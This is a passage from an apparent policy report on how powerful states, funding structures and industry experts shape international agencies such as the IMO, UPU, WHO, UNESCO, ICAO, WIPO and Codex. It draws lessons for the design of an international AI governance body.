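After approving the framework, the committee still had to adopt it in October, by a two-thirds majority, as an amendment to the IMO's pollution treaty. The US government spent the months before the October vote threatening countries that supported the framework. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), a law firm's account, dates the first warning of "reciprocal measures" to 9 April, two days before the approval vote. In August four US cabinet members (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025) called the framework "effectively a global carbon tax on Americans". Just before the October meeting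 the government listed the penalties it was considering, including sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees. S&P Global adds that it might also have barred ships from American ports and gas terminals.

Some of the threats were personal. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) cites eight European envoys, officials and observers who confirmed that delegates had reported such threats. One official said people were summoned to the US embassy in London and warned that family members could lose their visas. All eight spoke anonymously, but the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said publicly in an interview that he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years (AFP, *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize*, 2025).

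On 17 October Saudi Arabia called for a vote on postponing the decision by a year, and this time its side won.

| Position | April 2025, on approving the framework | October 2025, on postponing adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to go ahead | 63 | 49 |
| Did not | 16 | 57 |
| Abstained | 24 or 25 | 21 |

China and India supported the framework in April but voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea went from supporting it to abstaining, according to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* (2025), a report by the engine industry association CIMAC.

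The postponement may have saved the framework from outright defeat. If governments had split the same way on adoption, it would have received 49 of the 71 votes it needed. Even if adopted, it might still have failed, because under tacit acceptance governments with half the world's tonnage could have blocked it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) lists Liberia, which has one of the largest registries, among the opponents.

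It is hard to tell how many governments changed sides because of the threats. The UCL researchers, in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, thought American and Saudi pressure was central but found the full explanation "difficult to decompose". Oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose a carbon price. Still, the United States registers less than 1 per cent of the world's tonnage and had left in April before the vote, which its side lost. Its leverage came from its ports and its market. Shipowners obey the IMO's rules mainly because their ships could otherwise be turned away from ports, and the United States used the same threat against governments that wanted a new rule.

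Several opposing delegations also proposed changing the procedure so that the amendment would take effect only if two-thirds of the treaty's parties, with at least half the world's shipping tonnage, formally accepted it. That would bring back the requirement for active acceptance that paralysed the IMO's safety rules before 1974.

The pressure eased for a while. After the committee's next meeting, in spring 2026, UCL counted a majority of members that again accepted the framework as the basis for talks, according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *Support for Net Zero Framework stabilizes ahead of key decision point* (2026). But the US State Department's spokesman, Pigott, said of the same meeting that American diplomats had forced the IMO to negotiate on alternatives that did not include a carbon tax (*U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, 2026).

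The postponed session was due to resume on 4 December 2026. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties still backed the framework, and that China was among them again. But the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Laura DiBella, had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported it, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that some delegations had also begun to argue that the treaty does not allow mandatory payments. Instead of voting, the committee used the day for ordinary negotiations and finished with a three-page outline that Dominguez called "not agreed text".

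The outline is weaker than the framework. It starts with a single target, which would split into two at an unspecified date, and it lets companies invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The first compliance period would start in 2030, two years later than in the framework. Negotiators will meet again in April 2027, and Tonga fears that they will be unable to resolve the remaining differences then.

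Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue would have complicated the later work on guidelines, implementation and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His point is fair, since port authorities would have to check ships' fuel records and many of them answer to governments that oppose the plan. But avoiding a vote for this reason also means that a determined minority can hold up a rule that most members want.

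However, the American veto doesn't apply to regional charges. The EU has charged ships for emissions on voyages to its ports since 2024, and it doesn't need the IMO's permission. Shipowners who wanted one global price on emissions may therefore get several regional ones.

### The postal union and cheap parcels from China

The United States got more of what it wanted, and faster, from the Universal Postal Union (UPU), a specialised agency founded in 1874. The UPU sets the terms on which national postal services deliver one another's mail. When a seller in Shenzhen posts a phone case to a customer in Ohio, China's postal service pays the US Postal Service for the last part of the journey. These payments, called terminal dues, were lower for developing countries, and China still paid a low rate under the UPU's formula long after it had become the world's largest exporter.

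As online shopping grew, American retailers complained that posting a small packet from China could cost less than posting the same packet between two American cities. In October 2018 the Trump administration gave the required year's notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union (UPU) unless it could set its own rates.

Leaving would have been risky for both sides. The US Postal Service would have needed separate arrangements with postal services around the world, just before Christmas, and foreign sellers might have lost their usual route to American customers. In September 2019, three weeks before the deadline, the UPU held an extraordinary congress in Geneva. Members voted 78 to 57 against Washington's preferred option, which would have let every country set its own rates immediately. They then agreed on a compromise without a vote.

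Under the compromise, countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letters and small packets a year could set their own rates from July 2020. The United States was the obvious beneficiary. Other countries could phase in their own rates from 2021. The rates could be no higher than 70 per cent of the domestic price, so foreign senders kept some advantage. The United States cancelled its withdrawal and agreed to pay the UPU about $40 million over five years.

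The American threat to leave had unusual advantages, so its success is weak evidence that such threats work in general. The grievance was about a price, so negotiators could compromise. Other countries that received more packets than they sent, such as Canada and Brazil, were losing money for the same reason. Members could also give the United States what it most wanted by changing a formula, without accusing anyone or expelling a member.

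### Three agencies the United States has left

Such threats are credible only because the United States sometimes does leave. Since 1977 it has left several specialised agencies, including the International Labour Organization, the WHO and, twice so far, UNESCO.

| Agency and dates outside | Main grievances | What the agency changed | Did the US return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization, 1977–80 | Soviet influence, political resolutions, observer status for the Palestine Liberation Organization | Introduced secret ballots and examined abuses in the Soviet bloc | Yes, after just over two years |
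| UNESCO, 1984–2003 | Plans for the world's news media, politics, spending | Replaced its leader, dropped the media plans, cut costs | Yes, after almost 19 years |
| UNESCO, 2018–23 | Palestinian membership, alleged bias against Israel | Softened texts on the Middle East but kept Palestine as a member | Yes, after four and a half years |
| UNESCO, from 31 December 2026 | Palestinian membership, "woke" causes | Nothing that has satisfied Washington | Exit has not yet taken effect |
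| WHO, from January 2026 | Response to COVID-19, Chinese influence, cost | Revised its emergency rules, which Washington rejected | No |

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the best example of an exit that led to reform. Each country sends delegates from its government, employers and trade unions, who are supposed to vote independently. American unions and employers had complained for years that delegates from the Soviet bloc followed their governments. In June 1975 the ILO's conference admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, and that November the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, gave two years' notice that the United States would leave.

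While the United States was out of the ILO, the organization took up complaints about the treatment of workers in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. It also introduced secret ballots, so that delegates could vote against their own governments without being identified. President Carter cited such changes when he announced the US return in February 1980. The changes probably came quickly more because America's allies had stayed in the ILO and wanted most of the same reforms than because the United States had left.

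UNESCO also changed after the United States left in 1984, but the United States stayed out for many years. The Reagan administration objected to UNESCO's politics and budget, and above all to proposals for a "new world information and communication order". Supporters wanted a better balance in news about poor countries, while critics feared that governments would use the proposals to control journalists. Britain left a year later. UNESCO's members chose a new director-general, Federico Mayor, in 1987, and two years later the agency replaced the media proposals with a policy that supported a free press.

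Britain rejoined UNESCO in 1997, but the United States waited until 2003. President George W. Bush announced the decision in September 2002, in his speech asking the UN to confront Iraq. He said UNESCO had been reformed, which was true, but most of the reform was already more than ten years old. The timing had more to do with his need for goodwill at the UN.

The next grievance is harder for UNESCO to remedy. In October 2011 its members admitted Palestine as a full member by 107 votes to 14. American laws from the early 1990s forbid the government to fund a UN agency that does this, so the Obama administration stopped paying at once, although it opposed the laws' effect and wanted to stay. The United States lost its vote in 2013, and the Trump administration withdrew the country from UNESCO at the end of 2018. After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, Debre and Dijkstra warned in *Trump's 'America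 First' approach has targeted international institutions* that the funding ban could make it hard for him to rejoin.

Congress granted a waiver in December 2022 that allowed the United States to fund UNESCO, and the country rejoined in July 2023. Biden's officials argued that the US absence had allowed China to shape international work on education and new technology, including AI. Two years later Trump again gave notice that the United States would leave. His State Department objected to Palestinian membership and accused UNESCO of promoting divisive social and cultural causes.

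The United States has similarly reversed course on the WHO. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, Biden cancelled it on his first day in office, and Trump gave notice again on his first day back, in January 2025. In his order, he blamed the WHO for mishandling COVID-19, for failing to reform or resist political influence, and for charging the United States far more than China. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, after the required year's notice, as Ahmad (2025) had reported it would in *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision*.

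WHO members changed the agency's emergency rules in 2024, but the Trump administration rejected the changes as a threat to American sovereignty. Someone who thinks the WHO was too weak with China in 2020 should presumably want it to have more power over governments, including the American one. Washington wants the WHO to be tougher on China without having more authority over the United States, and members cannot easily write a rule that does both.

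Since 2017, every American exit from one of these agencies, and every return, has followed a change of president. Agencies therefore have little incentive to make concessions, because a concession may not last beyond the next election and the member may come back without one. The agencies have survived, as organisations usually do when a powerful member leaves, but they have had to manage without one of their largest contributors.

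### Russia's leased aircraft and flight MH17

Russia has broken ICAO's rules without leaving the organization. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying more than 400 aircraft leased from foreign companies and worth roughly $10 billion. EU sanctions required European lessors to end their contracts by 28 March. Many of the aircraft were on Bermuda's register, and on 12 March Bermuda suspended their certificates of airworthiness because it could no longer ensure they were safe.

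Two days later President Putin signed a law that let Russian airlines put the aircraft on Russia's own register and keep flying them. Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries at once. The rule exists because exactly one government has to be responsible for each aircraft's safety.

ICAO used most of the measures it had against Russia. In June 2022 it published a significant safety concern about the country, the same warning that had kept Thai airlines from adding new routes in 2015. At the ICAO Assembly that autumn, Russia lost its seat on the Council, where it had normally held one of the places for countries of chief importance in air transport. It received 80 votes, six fewer than it needed. It ran again in September 2025 and was not elected.

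None of this returned the aircraft. Europe and North America had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, so a warning from ICAO could do them little further harm there. The airlines could keep flying as before within Russia, the world's largest country. They were more careful abroad, where a court might seize an aircraft that its owner wanted back.

The risk of losing aircraft on foreign routes turned out to matter more than anything ICAO did. Although Russia had been willing to defy the rules on registration, from 2023 its insurers used state money to pay lessors for clear ownership of some of the aircraft. AerCap, the world's largest lessor, received $645 million for 17 jets that Aeroflot was flying. Once a lessor had accepted payment, the airline could fly the aircraft abroad without fear of losing it.

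The other dispute concerns Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators traced the missile to a Russian military unit, but Russia denies responsibility. In 2015, Russia vetoed a Security Council proposal for an international tribunal. It has no veto in ICAO, so Australia and the Netherlands took the case there in March 2022, under the Convention's procedure for disputes between members.

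Russia contested ICAO's jurisdiction over the downing of Flight MH17 and lost, then stopped taking part in June 2024. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It was the first time the Council had decided such a dispute on its merits. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. The appeal suspends the decision under Article 86 of the Convention, so the victims' families are still waiting for compensation more than twelve years after the crash.

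The ruling was still valuable to Australia and the Netherlands because a body in which Russia has no veto examined the evidence and found Russia responsible, something the Security Council could not do. Russia has remained a member, kept standing for election to ICAO's Council and used the Convention's right of appeal. It evidently sees some value in membership, even though it ignores the rules that burden it most.

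### The American list of 66

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the treaty behind the UN climate talks. In *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, the White House counts 31 UN entities and 35 others, and says that they waste money or work against American sovereignty, security or prosperity. The withdrawals have continued, and in September the United States left a European anti-corruption body, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

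The list of 66 organisations that the United States is leaving contains no specialised agency. The United States was already leaving the WHO and UNESCO, and it stayed in the other specialised agencies it belonged to. *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations as Trump further retreats* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) reports that officials wanted more influence in standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, and that they gave the ITU, the IMO and the ILO as examples. Within three months, the same administration had threatened the IMO's members with sanctions and named the IMO as a body to invest in.

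Cost doesn't explain which bodies the United States chose to leave. Many of the 66 are tiny, though the White House says taxpayers have spent billions on them. The climate panel's whole budget is roughly $10 million a year, while the United States stayed in the IAEA, to which it pays more than $100 million in regular fees.

Ideology explains the choice of targets better, but not completely. Lee and Amiri note that most of the targets work on climate, migration, labour and similar subjects that the administration regards as "woke". The list also includes the UN's population agency, which Republicans have opposed for decades. But it includes the International Lead and Zinc Study Group too, whose work has no obvious connection to such subjects. Ideology also does not explain why the United States stayed in the IMO, which was trying to impose what Trump called a "Green New Scam Tax", or in the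 ILO, which promotes workers' rights.

The officials say they kept some memberships because of rivalry with China. That explanation fits the ITU, where Chinese companies promote their technical standards and the United States has just won another term for an American secretary-general. But China is also active in UNESCO and the WHO, and there Washington treated Chinese influence as a reason to leave, or at least not as a reason to stay. Biden's officials used the same rivalry to justify rejoining UNESCO. Because rivalry with China can be used to justify either staying or leaving, it doesn't help much in predicting which the United States will do.

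Commercial relevance alone did not keep the United States in a body. The administration left the lead and zinc group, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Cotton Advisory Committee, even though the United States is one of the world's largest cotton exporters. These bodies mostly supply statistics and a place to talk, which companies can get elsewhere. Radio frequencies, shipping rules and aviation certificates, by contrast, matter to American companies every day.

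The better predictor seems to be whether the body's rules would affect Americans even if the United States left. If the IMO adopted a carbon price, foreign ports could apply it to American ships even if the United States had left, so Washington had good reason to stay and oppose it. Radio interference and the standards that aircraft have to meet abroad would also affect Americans regardless of membership. The climate panel, however, has no rules that other countries could enforce against Americans. If the United States leaves, its government loses its say over the summary for policymakers, but it can still read the reports, and American scientists can still help to write them.

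This explanation was devised after the fact from one administration's decisions, and it doesn't fit the ILO well. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and the United States has ratified 14 of more than 190. Competition with China may still be the reason in the ILO's case, or American unions and employers may value their seats.

If the pattern holds for AI, the United States would have little reason to join or stay in an organisation that only published assessments and advice. It would have a much stronger reason to take part in one whose standards decided whether American models could be sold in Europe, India or Japan. But the IMO's experience suggests that the United States would use its membership to weaken those standards and might threaten the governments that wanted them.

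## Who pays for an agency, and what does the payer control?

A state can also weaken an agency without leaving it, by paying late or by paying only for the work it likes. The damage depends on where the agency's money comes from. The WHO relies mainly on earmarked contributions, which are voluntary payments that donors restrict to chosen purposes. The UN's regular budget relies on assessed contributions, the membership fees that states owe under an agreed scale. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the specialised agency for patents and trademarks, earns most of its income from companies and inventors.

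### The WHO's earmarked income

The WHO had revenue of $3.1 billion in 2025, and 83 per cent of it came from voluntary contributions, according to Think Global Health. Of the $2.5 billion in voluntary money that went to its programme budget, only 8 per cent was fully flexible or tied to a broad theme, and donors had earmarked the rest.

Membership fees paid for most of the WHO's work until about 1990. In the early 1980s governments stopped raising the fees faster than inflation, and later the fees rose more slowly than inflation. By 2020–21 they covered only 16 per cent of the approved budget. Governments probably held the fees down because a minister can defend a grant for polio vaccine more easily than a higher membership fee, and the grant comes with a say in how the WHO spends it. Third World Network, a campaign group, suggests instead that this was a deliberate strategy to keep the WHO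 small.

In 2022 WHO members agreed to raise their fees gradually until they cover half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest (WHO (2025)). They approved a 20 per cent increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27. The second came as the United States was leaving over COVID-19, Chinese influence and cost. It should bring in about $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*, but the United States had owed roughly $130 million. The increase would replace about 70 per cent of the American fees and none of the much larger American voluntary contributions.

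Health Policy Watch reported that fees would now cover 40 per cent of the WHO's core budget, which looks too high. If a 20 per cent increase is worth $90 million a year, the fees come to about $540 million a year. That is 26 per cent of a core budget of $4.2 billion over two years, still far below the WHO's target of half.

That core budget was originally going to be $5.3 billion. To save money, the WHO merged or closed almost half the departments at its headquarters, and its workforce fell by nearly 10 per cent in 2025, to 8,569. Even so, by February 2026 it had secured only about 85 per cent of the smaller budget. Tedros told the WHO's board that without the fee increases "we would have been in a far worse situation" (UN News (2026)).

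The cuts also affected emergency work. Support for the contingency fund, which members created after the WHO's slow response to Ebola in 2014, fell by more than 30 per cent in 2025. In May 2026 the WHO declared an emergency over another Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. Britain told the board it doubted the emergencies programme had enough money.

### How earmarking shifts priorities

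The WHO's members vote on a single budget divided by subject, but donors then choose which parts of it to pay for. This leaves less popular programmes short of money. Staff cannot move donors' money between programmes, so they can fill the gaps only with membership fees and the few unrestricted gifts. In March 2025 the core budget for 2024–25 was 96 per cent funded, counting expected income. Yet the WHO could not pay for all its existing posts, because members had paid less in fees and too much of the remaining money was highly earmarked (WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025)).

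*WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease* (Stuckler et al., 2008) found that in 2006–07 about 87 per cent of the WHO's spending on diseases and injuries went to infectious diseases and 12 per cent to noncommunicable ones such as cancer and heart disease, which already caused most of the world's deaths. Voluntary funding was skewed further towards infectious diseases than the regular budget. Donors chose this imbalance, not the membership as a whole. Some of it is defensible, since infections kill more children and are often cheaper to prevent.

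Earmarking also creates paperwork. In 2020–21 the WHO was managing more than 2,000 grants with different reporting requirements. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), by Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg, is the best quantitative study of whether earmarking harms performance. It analyses 7,571 projects that the World Bank and five other development bodies approved between 1990 and 2020. Earmarked projects performed worse, which the paper attributes to the cost of supervising them and reporting to donors. Donors may earmark money for harder projects, and the paper tries to adjust for this statistically. Because the sample consists of development projects, the result is weak evidence about a body that writes standards or assesses research.

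### The UN's unpaid bills

Assessed contributions come without such conditions, but not all members pay them on time. The UN ended 2024 with $760 million in unpaid contributions to its regular budget (UN News (2025)) and 2025 with a record $1.57 billion (UN's *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026)). By 30 April 2026 members owed $2.8 billion, including that year's contributions, and the United States owed $2.04 billion of that.

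The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China 20 per cent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). China did not pay in full until 27 December in 2024 and 29 October in 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The UN cannot borrow from banks while it waits, and salaries take about 70 per cent of the regular budget, so it has to slow all its other spending (The National, 2026).

An accounting rule made the shortage worse. Suppose the General Assembly approved a budget of $100 million and members paid only $80 million. The UN could spend only $80 million, but the rule counted the other $20 million as unspent and required the UN to credit it to members, including those that had not paid. The next year's bills therefore fell by $20 million that the UN had never received.

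In June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only money it has received. Otherwise it would have given back $420 million in January 2027. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, described the change as a stopgap and said the fix is for all members to pay in full (Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026)).

The UN has also cut its regular budget by about 7 per cent, to $3.45 billion for 2026, and it abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January (*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026)). In October Guterres proposed cutting a further $40.8 million for 2027 (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026)). Even the reduced 2026 budget will fall short if a member that owes 22 per cent of it doesn't pay.

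The penalty for not paying is weak. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' worth of fees, as Venezuela has, but it keeps any seat and veto in the Security Council. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* cites a congressional document on the planned American payment. The payment would cover only about a third of what the United States owed the regular budget in April.

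This dependence on two payers comes from the UN's scale of assessments, which is based largely on national income. The IMO instead charges its members mainly by the size of their merchant fleets, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are among its biggest contributors and the United States pays relatively little. That is one reason the United States fought the carbon price with threats about ports and visas instead of withholding its fees.

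### Patent fees at WIPO

WIPO barely needs its members' money because it earns most of its income from fees. International patent applications bring in roughly three-quarters of its income of around 500 million Swiss francs a year, and trademark and design registrations bring in most of the rest. An inventor who wants patents in twenty countries can begin with one international application instead of twenty national ones. It costs at least 1,330 francs in WIPO fees and postpones most national fees and translations, usually until 30 months after the inventor first filed. National offices still decide whether to grant each patent.

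Governments contribute about 4 per cent of WIPO's income, and the largest payers each owe a little over a million francs. WIPO could easily absorb the loss if the United States withheld its share. American applicants file about a fifth of the international applications, but the US government could stop their fees only by taking a useful service away from its own companies.

The companies that pay WIPO to process their patent applications evidently don't control it, since governments vote on its treaties, fees and budget. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil led a group of developing countries that accused WIPO of promoting stronger patents regardless of whether they helped poorer economies. Members adopted 45 recommendations in response in 2007. In 2024 they also agreed a treaty that will require patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources. They did so despite resistance from many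 companies, but only after more than twenty years of talks.

Fees could corrupt an AI body more easily than they could the international patent office. Inventors have no competing international office to turn to, whereas shipowners can register their ships in a country that enforces rules leniently. If AI developers paid for safety certificates and could choose who issued them, the strictest issuer would lose business. A compulsory charge that developers owed whether their models passed or failed would avoid this problem, but governments would have to impose it.

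### When the largest donor leaves

Two hypothetical agencies each have a budget of $100 million. Assessed contributions provide 20 per cent of Agency A's budget and 80 per cent of Agency B's, and the rest is earmarked. Each agency's largest donor provides 22 per cent of its assessed money and 22 per cent of its earmarked money, and then leaves.

| Millions of dollars | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
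| Assessed income before | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| Earmarked income before | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| Total loss | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Assessed income left | 15.6 | 62.4 |
| Earmarked income left | 62.4 | 15.6 |
| Total if other members cover the missing fees | 82.4 | 95.6 |

Both agencies lose the same amount, but B can decide for itself what to cut. Suppose the departing donor's earmarked money paid for an early-warning system. In A that system cost $17.6 million, so the agency could not save it even with all its remaining unrestricted money. In B it cost $4.4 million, which the agency could find elsewhere.

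B also has a better chance of recovering, because its remaining members can agree to cover the missing fees between them. Each would have to pay 28 per cent more, however, and they might refuse. WHO based its draft fees for 2026 on what it called a "78% model". The name seems to mean that the other members would pay their usual shares and nobody would cover the American 22 per cent, and the amounts fit that reading.

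The losses are equal because the example assumes that the donor provides the same share of both kinds of income. If the donor instead gave 40 per cent of the earmarked money, A would lose $36.4 million and B would lose $25.6 million.

### Do governments pay more for good work?

*The Financial Consequences of Rating International Institutions* (Lall, 2021) compared the income of 53 institutions before and after donors published ratings of them, using data from 2000 to 2016. Overall, better ratings brought no detectable increase in income. The usual argument for letting donors choose is that an agency with guaranteed fees may have little reason to improve, but this assumes that donors reward good work.

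The effect grew with the number of competitors. For an institution with five to ten competitors, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 10 per cent more in contributions. The figure was 20 per cent with ten to twenty competitors and 30 per cent with more than twenty. For institutions with few or no competitors, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. An Italian official explained this to Lall by asking who would lead the global response to climate change if Italy stopped financing the UN Environment Programme because of its poor rating.

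The pattern has exceptions. Britain stopped funding four bodies that it had rated poorly but kept funding the FAO, which has no close substitute. But one of the four was the ILO, whose leadership had reported no competitors. Lall also relied on the institutions' heads to count their rivals, and most of the institutions work on development.

His result weakens the case for using earmarked funds to discipline agencies. Many technical agencies are the only ones in their field, so donors would find it hard to punish them even if all their income were voluntary. Still, voluntary funding doesn't rule out good performance. The highly rated World Food Programme has no assessed income, while the poorly rated FAO received a large part of its money from assessed contributions. But a body that assesses risks has less to show donors than one that delivers food, and its findings may annoy them.

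### Money for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue depend on the UN's strained budget and on voluntary contributions. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. Their contributions must be public. An early draft of the resolution had asked him to set up a secretariat for the two bodies, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The final text asks only for "appropriate Secretariat support" and gives neither body its own budget.

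The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's staff, and the ITU and UNESCO supply some of them (UN's *FAQ*). The office had "only a handful of posts" and relied heavily on voluntary money, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*. UNESCO is about to lose its American fees again. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to enlarge their own mandates, which is partly why governments limited the UN to administrative support for the Panel.

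When a journalist asked in February 2026 how a UN without money would support the Panel, Guterres replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" but did not name any (Guterres, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The shortage has not stopped the Panel from publishing a report in July and a brief in September.

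Reviewing existing research costs little compared with inspections or testing. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a budget of about £66 million a year in the mid-2020s.

| Body | Approximate money per year | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, 2026 | $3.45 billion | Assessed contributions |
| WHO core budget, 2026–27 | $2.1 billion | Earmarked contributions |
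| WIPO | $600 million | Fees from applicants |
| IAEA safeguards | $190 million | Assessed contributions |
| UK AI Security Institute | $90 million | One government |
| IPCC | $10 million | Voluntary contributions from governments |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No budget of their own | Existing UN resources and gifts |

The IPCC's budget is small because the scientists who write its reports are unpaid, and the Scientific Panel could probably do useful work on a similar budget. A UN body that tested frontier models itself would need at least as much money as the British institute, and more if it had to work in several countries.

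*Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* (Guterres, 2026) urges governments and companies to help poorer countries catch up. The fund's target is $3 billion, more than the WHO's core budget for a year, to pay for skills, data and computing power. It would not pay for oversight of developers.

Technology companies are the most obvious donors to such a fund, and many of them would also like to sell chips and models to the countries it helps. Global Solutions Initiative warns that sponsors could use their contributions to gain political influence or privileged access to new markets. Ahmed (2026) made a related complaint about the Panel in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleging that it has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The rule that contributions must be public lets outsiders see who is paying, but it doesn't give the Panel another source of money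 if a donor dislikes its findings.

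## Who supplies an agency's expertise, and whose interests does it serve?

An agency with secure funding still needs people who understand the technology it deals with. Most of these experts work for the companies it regulates or for governments with a stake in the outcome. Companies usually have the most influence over technical details, which few outsiders can check. Governments can choose the experts and, in some organisations, decide what the experts may publish.

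### Company employees in national delegations

A government may put anyone in its delegation to the IMO. Some delegations include employees of shipping companies, who can then speak for a country in the groups that draft the rules. Trade associations also attend as observers without a vote. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, found direct business representatives in 31 per cent of national delegations at a 2017 meeting of the environment committee. In 2021 The New York Times reported that about one in four delegates at a recent meeting came from industry.

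These counts measure access, not influence. A government with few marine engineers may need a shipowner's advice, and a company employee may follow the government's instructions. But the company and the government can also want different things. International Registries, a private company in Virginia, runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry and has long supplied many of the country's delegates to the IMO. In 2015 the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to the IMO to ask for a target on ships' emissions, because rising seas threaten the islands. According to the Times, he had to overcome objections from the company's representatives before he could take his country's seat. Six years later the Marshall Islands proposed a levy of $100 a tonne on shipping emissions, so a government that cares enough can take back control of its delegation.

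### When industry knowledge helps

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Electronics companies used one of them, CFC-113, to clean circuit boards, and many said they had no substitute. The treaty's members then set up technical committees that included engineers from those companies. The engineers found that water or a solvent made from citrus peel could clean some boards, and that others needed no cleaning. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits the committees with showing governments how quickly they could tighten the limits. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

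ICAO's environment committee also relied on manufacturers when it agreed the first carbon dioxide standard for aircraft in 2016. It considered only proven technology and needed the manufacturers' data to judge what that technology could do. The resulting limits required very little. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, calculated that the average new aircraft delivered in 2016 already met the limits for 2028. When the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted equivalent limits, it did not expect them to reduce emissions. Governments had agreed to this cautious approach, so the manufacturers don't deserve all the blame.

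The ozone engineers knew that limits were coming, and their employers needed a substitute. The aircraft makers were helping to decide how strict a limit should be, and a lenient one saved them money. An AI body would similarly get better advice by asking developers how to meet a requirement than by asking whether to have one. Companies that buy AI may also be more candid than those that sell it, since most of the electronics companies in the ozone case used CFC-113 but did not make it.

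### Food standards that acquired legal force

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO and the WHO set up in 1963, writes international food standards, such as limits on additives and pesticide residues. Governments could originally ignore these standards, but in 1995 the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety gave them much more weight. A country that follows Codex standards is now presumed to comply with the agreement, while a country with stricter rules must be able to justify them with a scientific risk assessment.

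The European Union had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, but in July 1995 Codex members voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, for standards that treated several of the hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and won in 1998, because the EU's risk assessment did not support the ban. The EU kept it anyway, and from 1999 the United States imposed extra duties on about $117 million worth of European goods a year.

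Companies had been active in Codex well before this. In *Cracking the Codex* (1993), Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang counted the participants at Codex meetings from 1989 to 1991. About a quarter represented industry and about 1 per cent public-interest groups. Nestlé sent more people than most governments. These meetings took place just before Codex standards became valuable in trade disputes. An AI standard that attracts little attention while voluntary could become contested in the same way if a trade agreement referred to it.

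Codex tries to limit industry influence by separating science from decisions. Committees of independent experts assess the risks, and governments then vote on the standards. The experts must declare their interests, but manufacturers supply much of the safety data, because nobody else has a reason to pay for the tests.

In 2015 the WHO's cancer research agency, which uses only publicly available studies, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. A year later the FAO and WHO experts who advise Codex concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer through food. They were answering a narrower question, and they also used unpublished company studies. The chair of their meeting held a senior post at an institute that had received money from Monsanto, glyphosate's best-known producer. A body that refuses unpublished company studies may therefore miss relevant evidence, but if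 it accepts them, it has to persuade people to trust studies they cannot read.

### How governments approve climate science

At the IPCC, governments have more influence over the experts than companies do. Each major report goes through four stages:

1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects them. For the sixth round of reports, it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominations.
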